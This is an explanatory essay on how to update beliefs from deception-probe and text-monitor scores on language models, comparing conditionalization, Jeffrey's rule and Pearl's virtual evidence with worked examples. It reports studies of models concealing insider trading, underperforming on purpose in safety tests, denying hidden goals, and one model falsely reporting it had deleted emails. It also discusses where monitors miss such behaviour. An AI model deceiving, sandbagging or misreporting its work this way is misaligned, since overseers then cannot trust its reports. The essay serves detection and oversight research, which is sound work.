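# Bayesian updating on noisy readings from interpretability probes and monitors

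## What probes and monitors report, and what it takes to update on them

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and returns a score for some property such as deception. A monitor is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or activations as the model runs, so a probe can serve as a monitor. Google DeepMind already runs probes in public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them.

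Probes and monitors can flag an honest answer or miss a lie, so anyone who sees an alarm has to decide how far to change their mind. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree, offers rules for doing so. Its standard rule works well for a plain alarm. A reading such as "0.8 deceptive" is harder, and philosophers and statisticians would handle it in different ways.

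### How a linear probe works

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a very simple classifier can tell when Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is deceiving someone, for instance by concealing insider trading or by underperforming on purpose in a safety test.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has its own activations, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. A probe takes these lists as input, usually from one layer.

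Training starts from labelled examples, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how to make them in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The trainer feeds in the same simple factual statement ("The blue whale is the...") twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The trainer also drops the last five tokens of the statement, because a classifier trained on them could learn to detect false sentences rather than the intention to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe a little differently and trained it on only the last five tokens of the shortened statement.

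The next step is logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a yes-or-no classifier. For a token with activations x, the score is

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring the scores as close as possible to 1 for the examples with the deceptive instruction and to 0 for the others. The probe is called "linear" because w·x is a weighted sum of the activations.

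When the model later answers a real user, the probe scores each token of the answer and averages the scores. (Kramár and colleagues average the weighted sums first and then apply σ.) A final score above a set threshold counts as an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses, unrelated to deception, would exceed it.

The labels in this recipe record which instruction the model had received, not whether it deceived anybody, so the name "deception probe" partly describes the training prompts. In its own summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research acknowledges that the probe may partly detect text related to deception and that it sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type and found that the wording of the instructions explained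 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked, against 2.7% for the choice of layer.

### Monitors that read text

A text monitor reads text instead of activations, and is usually a second language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave such models a transcript of an AI agent's actions and their results, without its reasoning or system prompt, and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Cooney and colleagues let their monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, see the reasoning too. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or more as a lie. They chose that cut-off by judgement rather than tuning it on data.

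The main practical difference between a probe and a second model used as a monitor is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with an equally capable second model could double the cost, whereas a probe adds very little because it reads activations the model already computes.

A probe can also have access to evidence that a text monitor lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, only one of which has it. Once the researchers removed the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor would have no evidence to distinguish them. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

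### Error rates and AUROC

Once the threshold is set, two numbers describe a detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases (here, deceptive transcripts) that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that raise one. Raising the threshold tends to lower both.

Papers often lead with a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the strict thresholds that people would want to use. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents doing everyday tasks such as email and shopping. Its probe for outright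 false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%.

The 18.9% catch rate is based on only 37 deceptive runs, seven of which were caught. Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms per turn but catches per run, and a run in their benchmark averages 16 turns, any of which could raise a false alarm. Dividing 18.9 by 1 would therefore overstate how strongly an alarm on a whole run indicates deception.

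### From an alarm to a belief

To update on an alarm, the observer needs a prior, which is the probability they gave the category before the reading came in. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rule for getting from prior to posterior, called conditionalization. Under this rule, an observer who becomes certain of some evidence should give each claim the probability they previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence was true.

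Bayes' theorem supplies the number, most simply in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Write D for "this transcript is deceptive" and R for the reading. Then

posterior odds of D = prior odds of D × P(R given D) / P(R given not-D).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the reading is if D holds than if it does not. For an alarm, it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of D unchanged, and a text monitor has this ratio when it is given two identical denials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), people who disagree about the prior can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data.

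D is the category that the probe is meant to detect, but the observer usually cares about a further target claim, H, such as "this model has a hidden aim". Either can hold without the other. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Their auditor judges reports against the execution record and disregards intent, so such a report can count as deceptive even if the model has no hidden aim. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, but only for enterprise customers. With free users it behaves like the original model, so a monitor could read any number of those transcripts and find nothing.

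D has its own difficulties. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. The arithmetic below assumes that every transcript is definitely one or the other.

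### A worked example

The starting numbers here are invented. An observer has one transcript from a model and believes the following:

- P(H) = 1%: the model has a hidden aim.
- P(D given H) = 20%: a model with a hidden aim produces a deceptive transcript.
- P(D given not-H) = 1%: a model without one does so anyway.

The rest follows from these.

- P(D) = 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.19%
- P(H given D) = 0.002 / 0.0119 = 16.8%
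- P(H given not-D) = 0.008 / 0.9881 = 0.81%

Even if we knew for certain that the transcript was deceptive, the model would still be unlikely to have a hidden aim, because models without hidden aims are so much more common that they produce most deceptive transcripts.

Now suppose a probe raises an alarm. Suppose also that its true-positive rate is 73.2%, the corrected figure Cooney and colleagues obtained for the Goldowsky-Dill probe on one test set, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The likelihood ratio is 73.2% / 1%, or 73.2. The prior odds of D are 0.0119 / 0.9881, or about 1 to 83. Multiplying them by 73.2 gives posterior odds of 0.88, or a probability of 47%.

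To reach H, the observer averages over the two possibilities for D:

P(H) = 0.47 × 16.8% + 0.53 × 0.81% = 8.3%.

The same result is perhaps easier to see in counts, with a million models and one transcript from each.

| Model and transcript | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, deceptive | 2,000 | 1,464 |
| Hidden aim, not deceptive | 8,000 | 80 |
| No hidden aim, deceptive | 9,900 | 7,247 |
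| No hidden aim, not deceptive | 980,100 | 9,801 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 18,592 |

More than half of the alarms come from transcripts that are not deceptive, and 1,544 of the 18,592 (the same 8.3% as before) come from models with a hidden aim. An alarm is about 73 times as likely for a deceptive transcript as for an honest one, but only about 9 times as likely for a model with a hidden aim as for one without. If the probe raises no alarm, the probability of a hidden aim drops only from 1% to 0.86%, so the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence against a hidden aim here.

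The step from D to H assumes that the alarm carries no information about hidden aims beyond what it indicates about whether the transcript is deceptive, so P(H given D) stays at 16.8% after the alarm. This assumption may be false for a real probe.

### A reading of 0.8

An alarm discards information because it fires the same way for a score just over the threshold as for a score of 0.99. An observer who sees the probe's score itself might instead read "0.8 deceptive".

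Conditionalization requires evidence the observer is certain of, and the observer is certain that the display shows 0.8. If they knew how often deceptive and honest transcripts receive that score, they could update exactly as before. The error rates above don't give those frequencies, because they group together all scores over the threshold. Since 0.8 already looks like a probability, the observer may be tempted to skip the calculation and treat it as the probability that the transcript is deceptive.

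A score's resemblance to a probability is little reason to treat it as one. The function σ turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1 (1.39 becomes 0.8), so a badly trained probe produces probability-like scores just as a good one does. A text monitor's "80 out of 100" is a grade that a language model wrote when asked for one. Hollinsworth and colleagues often use a score that can't be read as a probability at all. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference.

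A probe's reading of 0.8 can be read as a degree of belief, a measure of evidential strength or a frequency. On the view named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, 0.8 is the observer's new degree of belief that the transcript is deceptive, and Jeffrey's rule uses that change to update their belief about the hidden aim. On the likelihood view, the reading is evidence of a certain strength, which the observer still has to combine with their prior odds. On the frequency view, the observer should believe 0.8 only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the transcripts with that score, in some stated population, are deceptive.

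## Jeffrey's view: a reading changes degrees of belief over categories

In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey describes someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green but could be blue or even violet. The observer thought each colour about equally likely before looking and is now 70% confident of green. Jeffrey used this case to show that ordinary conditionalization doesn't always apply, since it requires becoming certain of the evidence and the observer hasn't become certain of any colour. Conditioning on "it looks greenish" doesn't solve the problem, because many different appearances fit those words and would justify different levels of confidence.

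In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) calls this "black box" learning. The observer has probabilities from before and after the glance, but no account of what happened in between. Given the new probabilities for the colours, Jeffrey's rule specifies how the observer's other beliefs should change.

If a reading of "0.8 deceptive" affects an observer in the same way, their confidence that the transcript is deceptive (D) becomes 0.8. The observer still has to work out their new confidence that the model has a hidden aim (H).

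### The rule and where it comes from

Take a set of categories C1 to Cn that exclude each other and cover every possibility. Write q for the observer's new probabilities for them, and P for the old probabilities. Jeffrey's rule is

new P(H) = q(C1) × P(H given C1) + ... + q(Cn) × P(H given Cn).

The derivation takes two steps. In any coherent set of probabilities, the probability of H is the average of its probabilities within the categories, weighted by how probable each category is. This holds for the new probabilities too, so

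new P(H) = q(C1) × new P(H given C1) + ... + q(Cn) × new P(H given Cn).

If the reading leaves the probability of H given each category unchanged, a condition called rigidity, then each "new P(H given C)" equals the old one, and substituting the old values gives the rule. Conversely, if the rule gives the right answer for every claim H, rigidity must hold. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey concludes that the rule needs no justification beyond coherence when rigidity holds, and has none otherwise.

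Ordinary conditionalization is the case where one category gets q = 1. The other terms are then zero, so the new P(H) equals the old P(H given that category).

In the standing example, with 0.8 as the observer's new credence in D,

new P(H) = 0.8 × 16.8% + 0.2 × 0.81% = 13.6%.

This sum doesn't include the 1.19% that the observer gave D before the reading, because 0.8 has replaced it. The earlier alarm calculation also used Jeffrey's rule for its last step, from D to H, but it computed the probability of D from a prior and two error rates. Here, the 0.8 is only the confidence the observer ended up with, and Jeffrey's rule has no step for checking it.

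Jeffrey points out that rigidity holds automatically if the categories are fine enough. The observer could use four categories, one for each combination of "hidden aim or not" and "deceptive or not". Each category then settles whether H is true, so no reading could change the probability of H within it. But the observer would have to assign four new probabilities directly, which amounts to starting from scratch. The rule saves work only with coarser categories, where rigidity is no longer guaranteed and has to be assumed.

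Sometimes there is a good reason to assume that new evidence leaves the probabilities conditional on each category unchanged. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) describes an observer of three trials, each with outcome 0 or 1, who thinks the order of the outcomes carries no information. If the observer still thinks so after receiving new evidence, the three ways of getting exactly one 1 remain equally likely. Only the probabilities of getting no 1s, one, two or three can change, and Jeffrey's rule then gives the new probability of each sequence. An observer of a probe would need a comparable reason to think that the reading is evidence about hidden aims only because it is evidence about whether the transcript is deceptive.

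### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is that people often have good evidence they can't put into words. Jeffrey borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think each about equally likely. After hearing the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound persuaded you, but describing it would take an immensely long sentence, which you couldn't write yourself or recognise if somebody else wrote it. You therefore have no statement to condition on, and you can't say how probable such a statement would be if the reader were Olivier.

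Jeffrey's rule needs neither. Suppose H is the hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, which you think is likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice doesn't change either of those opinions, so rigidity holds. Your confidence in H falls because you now think the reader is probably Gielgud.

A second argument for Jeffrey's rule is that it changes the old beliefs as little as possible. A common measure of the change is relative entropy, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over all the possibilities, weighted by the new probabilities. It is the sum of a part for changes between categories and a part for changes within them. Once the observer has settled on 0.8 for D, the first part is fixed. The second is zero if the relative probabilities within each category stay the same, as they do under Jeffrey's rule, and positive otherwise,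 so the rule gives the smallest total. Jeffrey declined to use this as a justification. He thought coherence and rigidity already establish the rule, and that the result shows relative entropy and similar measures to be sensible measures of closeness.

The third argument concerns bets. A dynamic Dutch book is a series of bets, made at different times, each of which the observer considers fair and which together guarantee a loss. Suppose an observer never changes their probabilities for a hidden aim given each category, yet would respond to a reading of 0.8 by raising P(H) to 20%. Before the reading, a bookie buys two £1 bets on H from them at their own prices. One costs 16.8p and lapses with a refund if the transcript is not deceptive. The other costs 0.81p and lapses with a refund if it is. After the reading, the bookie sells them a £1 bet on H for 20p. Whatever the truth about H, the £1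 payouts cancel. The observer has lost 3.2p if the transcript is deceptive and 19.2p if it is not. (If no such reading arrives, the bookie can undo the first two bets at the same prices.)

*Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) cites the general results. Brad Armendt proved in 1980 that anyone who departs from Jeffrey's rule when rigidity holds is open to such a series of bets, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that anyone who follows the rule is safe from them. Both results concern a bookie who knows no more than the observer, and neither shows that 0.8 was a sensible response to the reading.

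### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey's rule can be a convenience for people who can't describe their evidence, but Jeffrey held a stronger position, which he called radical probabilism. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, describes it as rejecting both the idea that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world and the idea that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief. On this view, a judgement that the cloth is probably green can be basic, without resting on anything known for certain.

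Jeffrey's view is appealing partly because conditioning on further evidence can't lower a probability of 1. Suppose a reading suggests that a model is probably deceptive, and an execution log later shows that the model's report was accurate. An observer who assigned deception a probability of 0.8 can lower it in response to the log, but an observer who rounded it up to 1 can't.

Bradley argues that people can change their conditional beliefs directly, for instance by rethinking how strongly deception indicates a hidden aim, and that a change in their beliefs about the categories can be a reason to do so. When they change their conditional beliefs, rigidity fails. He concludes that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are tools for making judgements, not universally valid rules of inference.

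### Carrying a classifier's probabilities forward

In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) apply Jeffrey's rule to medical AI. They object that many diagnostic systems compute a probability for every diagnosis but report only the most likely diagnosis, which they call "hardening" the prediction.

Their example is a patient with chest discomfort. The table gives a classifier's probability for each possible cause and the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days if that is the actual cause. All the figures are hypothetical.

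| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk given the cause | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Musculoskeletal pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the aorta) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
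| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

Jeffrey's rule gives a risk of 5.57%. A system that receives only the label "gastroesophageal disease" would look up 0.1%, which is more than fifty times too low. Among 1,000 such patients, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, and 55 of them would be among the 300 with one of the three serious causes. An insurer that pays for a scan when the risk is at least 2% would approve the scan if it received the full set of probabilities, but would refuse if it received only the label.

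Humpherys and Jones distinguish two mistakes. The first is that the label discards the 30% chance of a serious cause. The second is using the 0.1% figure, which describes patients who have the benign condition, for a patient who only probably has it. Patients the classifier labels "reflux" are at higher risk than patients who actually have reflux, because the labeled group includes those whose dissections it missed.

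An observer can make the same mistakes with a deception probe. After the alarm in the standing example, D has a probability of 47%, so "not deceptive" is the more likely label. An observer who kept only that label would put the chance of a hidden aim at 0.81% instead of 8.3%. If D had a probability of 80%, keeping only the label "deceptive" would overstate the chance of a hidden aim, at 16.8% instead of 13.6%.

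The 5.57% is correct for this patient if the classifier's probabilities are right for someone with this patient's information, and if that information doesn't change the risk once the cause is known. The second condition is rigidity. Humpherys and Jones show that if it fails, the weighted average can be further from the truth than the risk for a well-chosen label, even when the classifier's probabilities are correct. Their paper uses no patient data, so it shows how much hardening can matter but not how often it does.

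### Should the observer condition on the score instead?

Humpherys and Jones observe that doctors combine a test result with the probability they had before the test, but may let a consultant's considered opinion replace their own. An AI system's output could be either kind of information, and its display rarely shows which.

Jeffrey's rule suits the consultant's opinion. The closest match in AI oversight is a person who reads an ambiguous transcript and becomes fairly sure that the model was misleading the user. The impression may rest on tone, omissions and memories of similar transcripts, and the reviewer may be unable to list these, just as they may be unable to describe Gielgud's voice. The rule also suits a colleague who has seen the transcript and passes on only "about 80%". The observer should replace their own probability with that figure only if the colleague took account of everything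 the observer knew, including how rare deception is, because otherwise the replacement discards information.

A probe's score is much more like a test result than like the look of a cloth in candlelight. The observer is certain of the number displayed and can run the probe on labelled examples to estimate how often deceptive and other transcripts get that score. Nobody can make such an estimate for the exact look of the cloth. Jeffrey's argument from evidence that we can't put into words therefore gives no reason to skip conditioning on a probe's score.

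The same goes for a text monitor's "80 out of 100". The monitor's reasons may be as obscure as a human reviewer's, but the observer's evidence is the number. An observer who has never seen the monitor tested may not know how often it returns 80 for honest transcripts. Without knowing that, they can't condition on the number with any confidence, but adopting 0.8 as their credence would be no better justified. Jeffrey's rule is still useful for the second step, from D to H, once something else has supplied the probability of D.

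#### Conditioning in a larger space

A more general version of the objection, which also applies to the candlelight case, is that every sensible Jeffrey update may really be conditionalization on some statement the observer did not mention.

Diaconis and Zabell proved that a change of belief can be represented as conditioning in some larger space of possibilities exactly when there is a number B such that no possibility's new probability is more than B times its old one. Huttegger explains that if there are finitely many possibilities, this means only that any possibility with probability zero must stay at zero.

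The move from 1.19% to 80% easily passes. In the earlier table, 11,900 of the million transcripts are deceptive. Suppose a statement E is true of all 11,900 and of 2,975 of the other 988,100. An observer who learns E is left with 14,875 transcripts, of which 80% are deceptive and 13.6% come from models with hidden aims, as in the Jeffrey update. E is about 332 times as common among deceptive transcripts as among the rest. The alarm's likelihood ratio was only 73.2, so an observer who moves to 80% is reasoning as if from much stronger evidence than that alarm.

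The theorem doesn't give E a meaning, and a statement true of half as many transcripts in each group would have worked equally well. Huttegger accepts that such statements may be mathematical artefacts with no real evidence behind them, and Diaconis and Zabell considered it forced, unrealistic or impossible to assign prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience. Similarly, Jeffrey says that the voice in the recording surely contains definite evidence, but you may not have a sentence for it, and you aren't irrational for lacking one. On this reply, the larger space may be a fiction and play no part in how the observer learned.

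The philosopher David Lewis, whom Huttegger quotes, thought that his advice and Jeffrey's did not really conflict. Lewis's advice to conditionalize was for an idealised reasoner who never mistakes the evidence, while Jeffrey's was for fallible people. Huttegger adds that when a Jeffrey update fits into a larger space, the reasoner has an idealised counterpart who conditionalizes, so the two kinds of reasoner are closer than Lewis's contrast suggests.

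Huttegger also extends the theorem from a single change of belief to all the changes that an observer might undergo. These fit into a larger space only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. This condition is demanding for anyone who plans to adopt a probe's score as their credence. Someone who starts at 1.19% can expect to reach 80% at most 1.5% of the time, even if every other reading would take them to zero. If the probe never displays less than 0.05, no average of its scores comes to 1.19%, so the plan violates the condition. Huttegger regards such a violation, at least to a first approximation, as a sign that the changes in belief don't come from learning.

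### When repeated updates lead to a false belief

Trpin gives cases in which someone who follows Jeffrey's rule will predictably become almost certain of something false. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of either strain A or strain B and considers each equally likely. Every part of a strain B sample has a characteristic that each part of a strain A sample has with a probability of 75%. Her sample is in fact strain B. She inspects 40 parts with a poor instrument and each time becomes 70% confident that the characteristic is present. The characteristic is present every time, so in one sense her instrument never misleads her. Yet after the 40 updates she is 99% confident that the sample is strain A.

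Before the first inspection, Freya gives the characteristic a probability of 87.5%, the average of 75% and 100%. Ending up at 70% is therefore a drop, which favours strain A, where the characteristic is less common. Her confidence in strain A rises from 50% to 60%. Even if she starts out 99% confident of strain B, two such inspections bring her down to 53%.

The running example has the same weakness. Suppose a monitor returns 0.1 for every transcript from an honest model, the observer adopts 0.1 as their credence in D each time, and the transcripts are independent given whether the model has a hidden aim. Although 0.1 is a low reading, it is well above the 1.19% that the observer initially expected, so the probability of a hidden aim rises from 1% to 32% after ten transcripts and approaches 47% with more.

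Trpin considers the reply that Freya's evidence really was misleading, because each inspection lowered her confidence in something true. He answers that what counts as misleading would then depend on the observer's expectations, even though the instrument favoured the truth every time. He thinks the rule goes wrong because it confirms whichever hypothesis best matches the observer's level of confidence, when the observer wanted to know whether the characteristic was there. He also notes that the problem typically appears over long sequences and that single updates usually look harmless.

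Huttegger's condition suggests instead that the fault lies in the probabilities that go into Jeffrey's rule. If Freya's instrument can only produce 70% confidence, her prior of 87.5% isn't an average of her possible posteriors, so her plan was faulty before she looked at anything. The observer who always reads 0.1 makes the same error.

Trpin discusses a repair along these lines. Three people watch a die roll in dim light, and red and blue look equally likely to all of them. One of them was 99.9% sure beforehand that every face was blue. It seems wrong for that person to drop to 50% after such a poor look, so perhaps the same experience should leave people with different credences depending on what they believed before. Trpin finds this promising but worries that it makes the rule too flexible, since the observer could excuse any bad result by claiming they shouldn't have applied the rule.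 He also warns against deciding when to update from the prior alone, because someone with a badly mistaken prior might then never correct it.

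## The likelihood view: a reading is evidence of a certain strength

Someone who hears a faint ringing from a neighbour's house may be unsure whether it was the burglar alarm, but they know they heard a ringing. The University of Washington's *Adding Evidence* therefore treats "I heard an alarm-like sound" as a fact and uses a likelihood ratio to update the probability that the alarm went off.

On the likelihood view, the observer conditions on the fact that the probe returned a particular score, such as 0.8. To update on that score, they need to know how much more often deceptive transcripts get it than other transcripts do.

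### Conditioning on a score

To find out, the observer runs the probe on many labelled transcripts and looks at how the scores spread out in each group. Then

posterior odds of D = prior odds of D × f(s given D) / f(s given not-D).

Here s is the observed score, and f(s given D) is the density of deceptive transcripts at s, which is the share of them that score close to s, per unit of score. The simplest way to estimate the densities is to sort the scores into bands and count how many fall in each.

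The table does this for the running example. The shares are invented, but with a threshold of 0.75 they match the earlier alarm, which went off for 73.2% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of the others.

| Score | Share of deceptive transcripts | Share of other transcripts | Likelihood ratio | P(D) afterwards | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 26.8% | 99.0% | 0.27 | 0.3% | 0.86% |
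| 0.75 to 0.85 | 6.0% | 0.5% | 12 | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Above 0.85 | 67.2% | 0.5% | 134 | 61.8% | 10.7% |

A score of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 12 here, which raises the observer's probability from 1.19% to 12.6%. An observer who knew only that the alarm had gone off would reach 47%. The alarm's ratio of 73 is an average over weak alarms, with a ratio of 12, and strong ones, with a ratio of 134, so it overstates the evidence from a score just above the threshold.

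The number 0.8 is only a label in this calculation. If the developer rescaled every score so that 0.8 became 65, the same transcripts would fall into the middle band and the ratio would still be 12. The method therefore also works for scores that don't look like probabilities, such as the difference Hollinsworth and colleagues take between their probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

Estimating the likelihood ratio by counting scores in narrow bands takes a lot of test data. Out of 10,000 honest transcripts, about 50 would land in the middle band, but out of 200 only about one would. An observer with a small test set can use wider bands, which lump weak and strong scores together, or fit a smooth curve to each group's scores. With fitted curves, the ratio depends on their shape, especially at extreme scores, where few examples constrain them. A text monitor that grades from 0 to 10 is easier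 to handle because the observer can count how often each of the eleven possible scores occurs.

The likelihood view is attractive partly because the person who tests the probe needn't share the observer's prior. Bergstra (2016), in *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference*, describes a similar process in court, where a forensic expert gives a judge or jury a likelihood ratio for some possible evidence and later confirms that the evidence has turned up. The court then uses the ratio to revise its own beliefs. A probe's developer could likewise publish a ratio for each score. Someone who had thought the transcript 10% likely to be deceptive would use the same ratio of 12 and arrive at 57%. In Bergstra's account, though, the ratio comes from the expert's own probabilities, so the court is relying on the expert's judgement of how strong the evidence is.

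### Pearl's virtual evidence

Sometimes the observer knows a likelihood ratio but has no table of scores to calculate it from. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a method for such cases, called "virtual evidence". It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with one node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which. Each node has a table of probabilities. In the running example, an arrow goes from H to D, and the table for D contains the 20% and the 1%.

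Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, explain how to extend the network. The user adds an auxiliary node whose only incoming arrow is from D, and fills in its table so that the auxiliary event, u, is more probable under D than under not-D by the required ratio. The user then treats u as having happened, without needing to specify what u is, and updates the network in the ordinary way.

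For categories C1 to Cn and strengths λ1 to λn, Munk, Mead and Wood (2023), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give a formula that amounts to

P(H given u) = [λ1 × P(H and C1) + ... + λn × P(H and Cn)] / [λ1 × P(C1) + ... + λn × P(Cn)].

Multiplying every λ by the same number changes nothing, so strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 are equivalent to 4 and 1. Because the auxiliary node depends only on D, u can affect the probability of the hidden aim only through D. The construction therefore assumes rigidity, whether or not it holds for the actual probe.

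Suppose the observer takes "0.8 deceptive" to mean that the evidence favours D over not-D by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Then

- P(D) = 4 × 0.0119 / (4 × 0.0119 + 0.9881) = 4.6%
- P(H) = (4 × 0.002 + 0.008) / (4 × 0.0119 + 0.9881) = 1.5%

Jeffrey's rule gave 13.6% for the same display. The ratio of 4 is no better founded than the 0.8 used in Jeffrey's rule, because the observer read both off the display without testing anything. In the invented test data above, the true ratio for a score of 0.8 was 12.

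### Correction and improvement

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, uses a medical test to compare the rules. The disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The chance of disease is therefore 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. Now suppose someone looks at the result in the dark and is only 80% certain it is positive.

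Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, which is 12%. Pearl's method gives 3%. They differ in how they use the observer's expectation, before looking, that the test had about a 6% chance of being positive. Jeffrey's rule replaces the 6% with 80%, while Pearl's method multiplies the odds of a positive result by four, which raises its probability to only 20%. The two rules agree if the observer is completely certain of either result.

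Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as correction, where the observer adjusts to a new state of affairs that overrides what they had predicted, and of Pearl's method as improvement, where the observer adds evidence to what they already believed.

Jacobs illustrates the two with a case from the economists and philosophers Dietrich, List and Bradley. Ann gives Bob a 50% chance of being competent and would raise it to 80% if she learned that he had relevant experience. She opens his letter, notices that his English is poor, and lowers her estimate to 12.5%. She hadn't foreseen that kind of evidence, so Jacobs treats the drop as a correction. The letter then mentions relevant experience. She updates on this as planned, which raises her estimate to 36%. A probe's reading is much more like the experience than the poor English, because whoever installed the probe knew it would return a score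 and could plan how to interpret each possible score.

Jacobs admits that the distinction is vague. Another of his examples shows that the choice of rule can't depend on surprise alone. In it, the prior probability of a burglary is 1%. The alarm nearly always sounds during a burglary and very rarely otherwise, and a listener is 70% sure they heard it. The probability of a burglary rises to 69% under Jeffrey's rule, but only to 2% under Pearl's method with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3.

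The 2% is hard to accept if the listener's 70% already accounts for how rarely the alarm sounds. To reach 70% from a prior of 1%, they must have had evidence about 230 times more likely if the alarm had sounded than if it hadn't. Entering 7 to 3 as the likelihood ratio treats their conclusion as raw evidence, and so counts the rarity of alarms twice.

Jacobs also points out that the rules differ on which reading should leave the observer's credence unchanged. Under Jeffrey's rule, it is the probability the observer already had, 1.19% in the standing example. Under Pearl's method, it is a ratio of 1 to 1, displayed as 0.5. The difference matters for the monitor that returned 0.1 for every honest transcript. An observer who adopted 0.1 as their credence each time went from 1% to 32% confident of a hidden aim after ten transcripts. If they had entered each reading as a ratio of 1 to 9, their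 confidence would have fallen from 1% to 0.16%, because the low readings would have correctly counted as evidence of honesty.

### Converting between the rules

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse both methods in a single framework. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, they say the methods differ in how the user specifies the evidence. Jeffrey's rule requires the result of taking the evidence into account, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and the user's prior beliefs. Pearl's method requires only the strength. Jacobs notes that other writers call these inputs "all things considered" and "nothing else considered".

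Either input can therefore do the work of the other, as long as the prior is known. To turn Jeffrey's input into Pearl's, divide each category's new probability by its old one. In the standing example this gives

(0.8 / 0.0119) : (0.2 / 0.9881) = 67.2 : 0.202, or about 332 to 1.

Entering 332 to 1 in Pearl's formula gives P(H) = 13.6%, as Jeffrey's rule did. Conversely, a ratio of 4 to 1 gives D a new probability of 4.6%, which Jeffrey's rule turns into 1.5% for H. The two rules give the same answer from equivalent inputs, so the observers who use them disagree about what 0.8 measures, not about the arithmetic.

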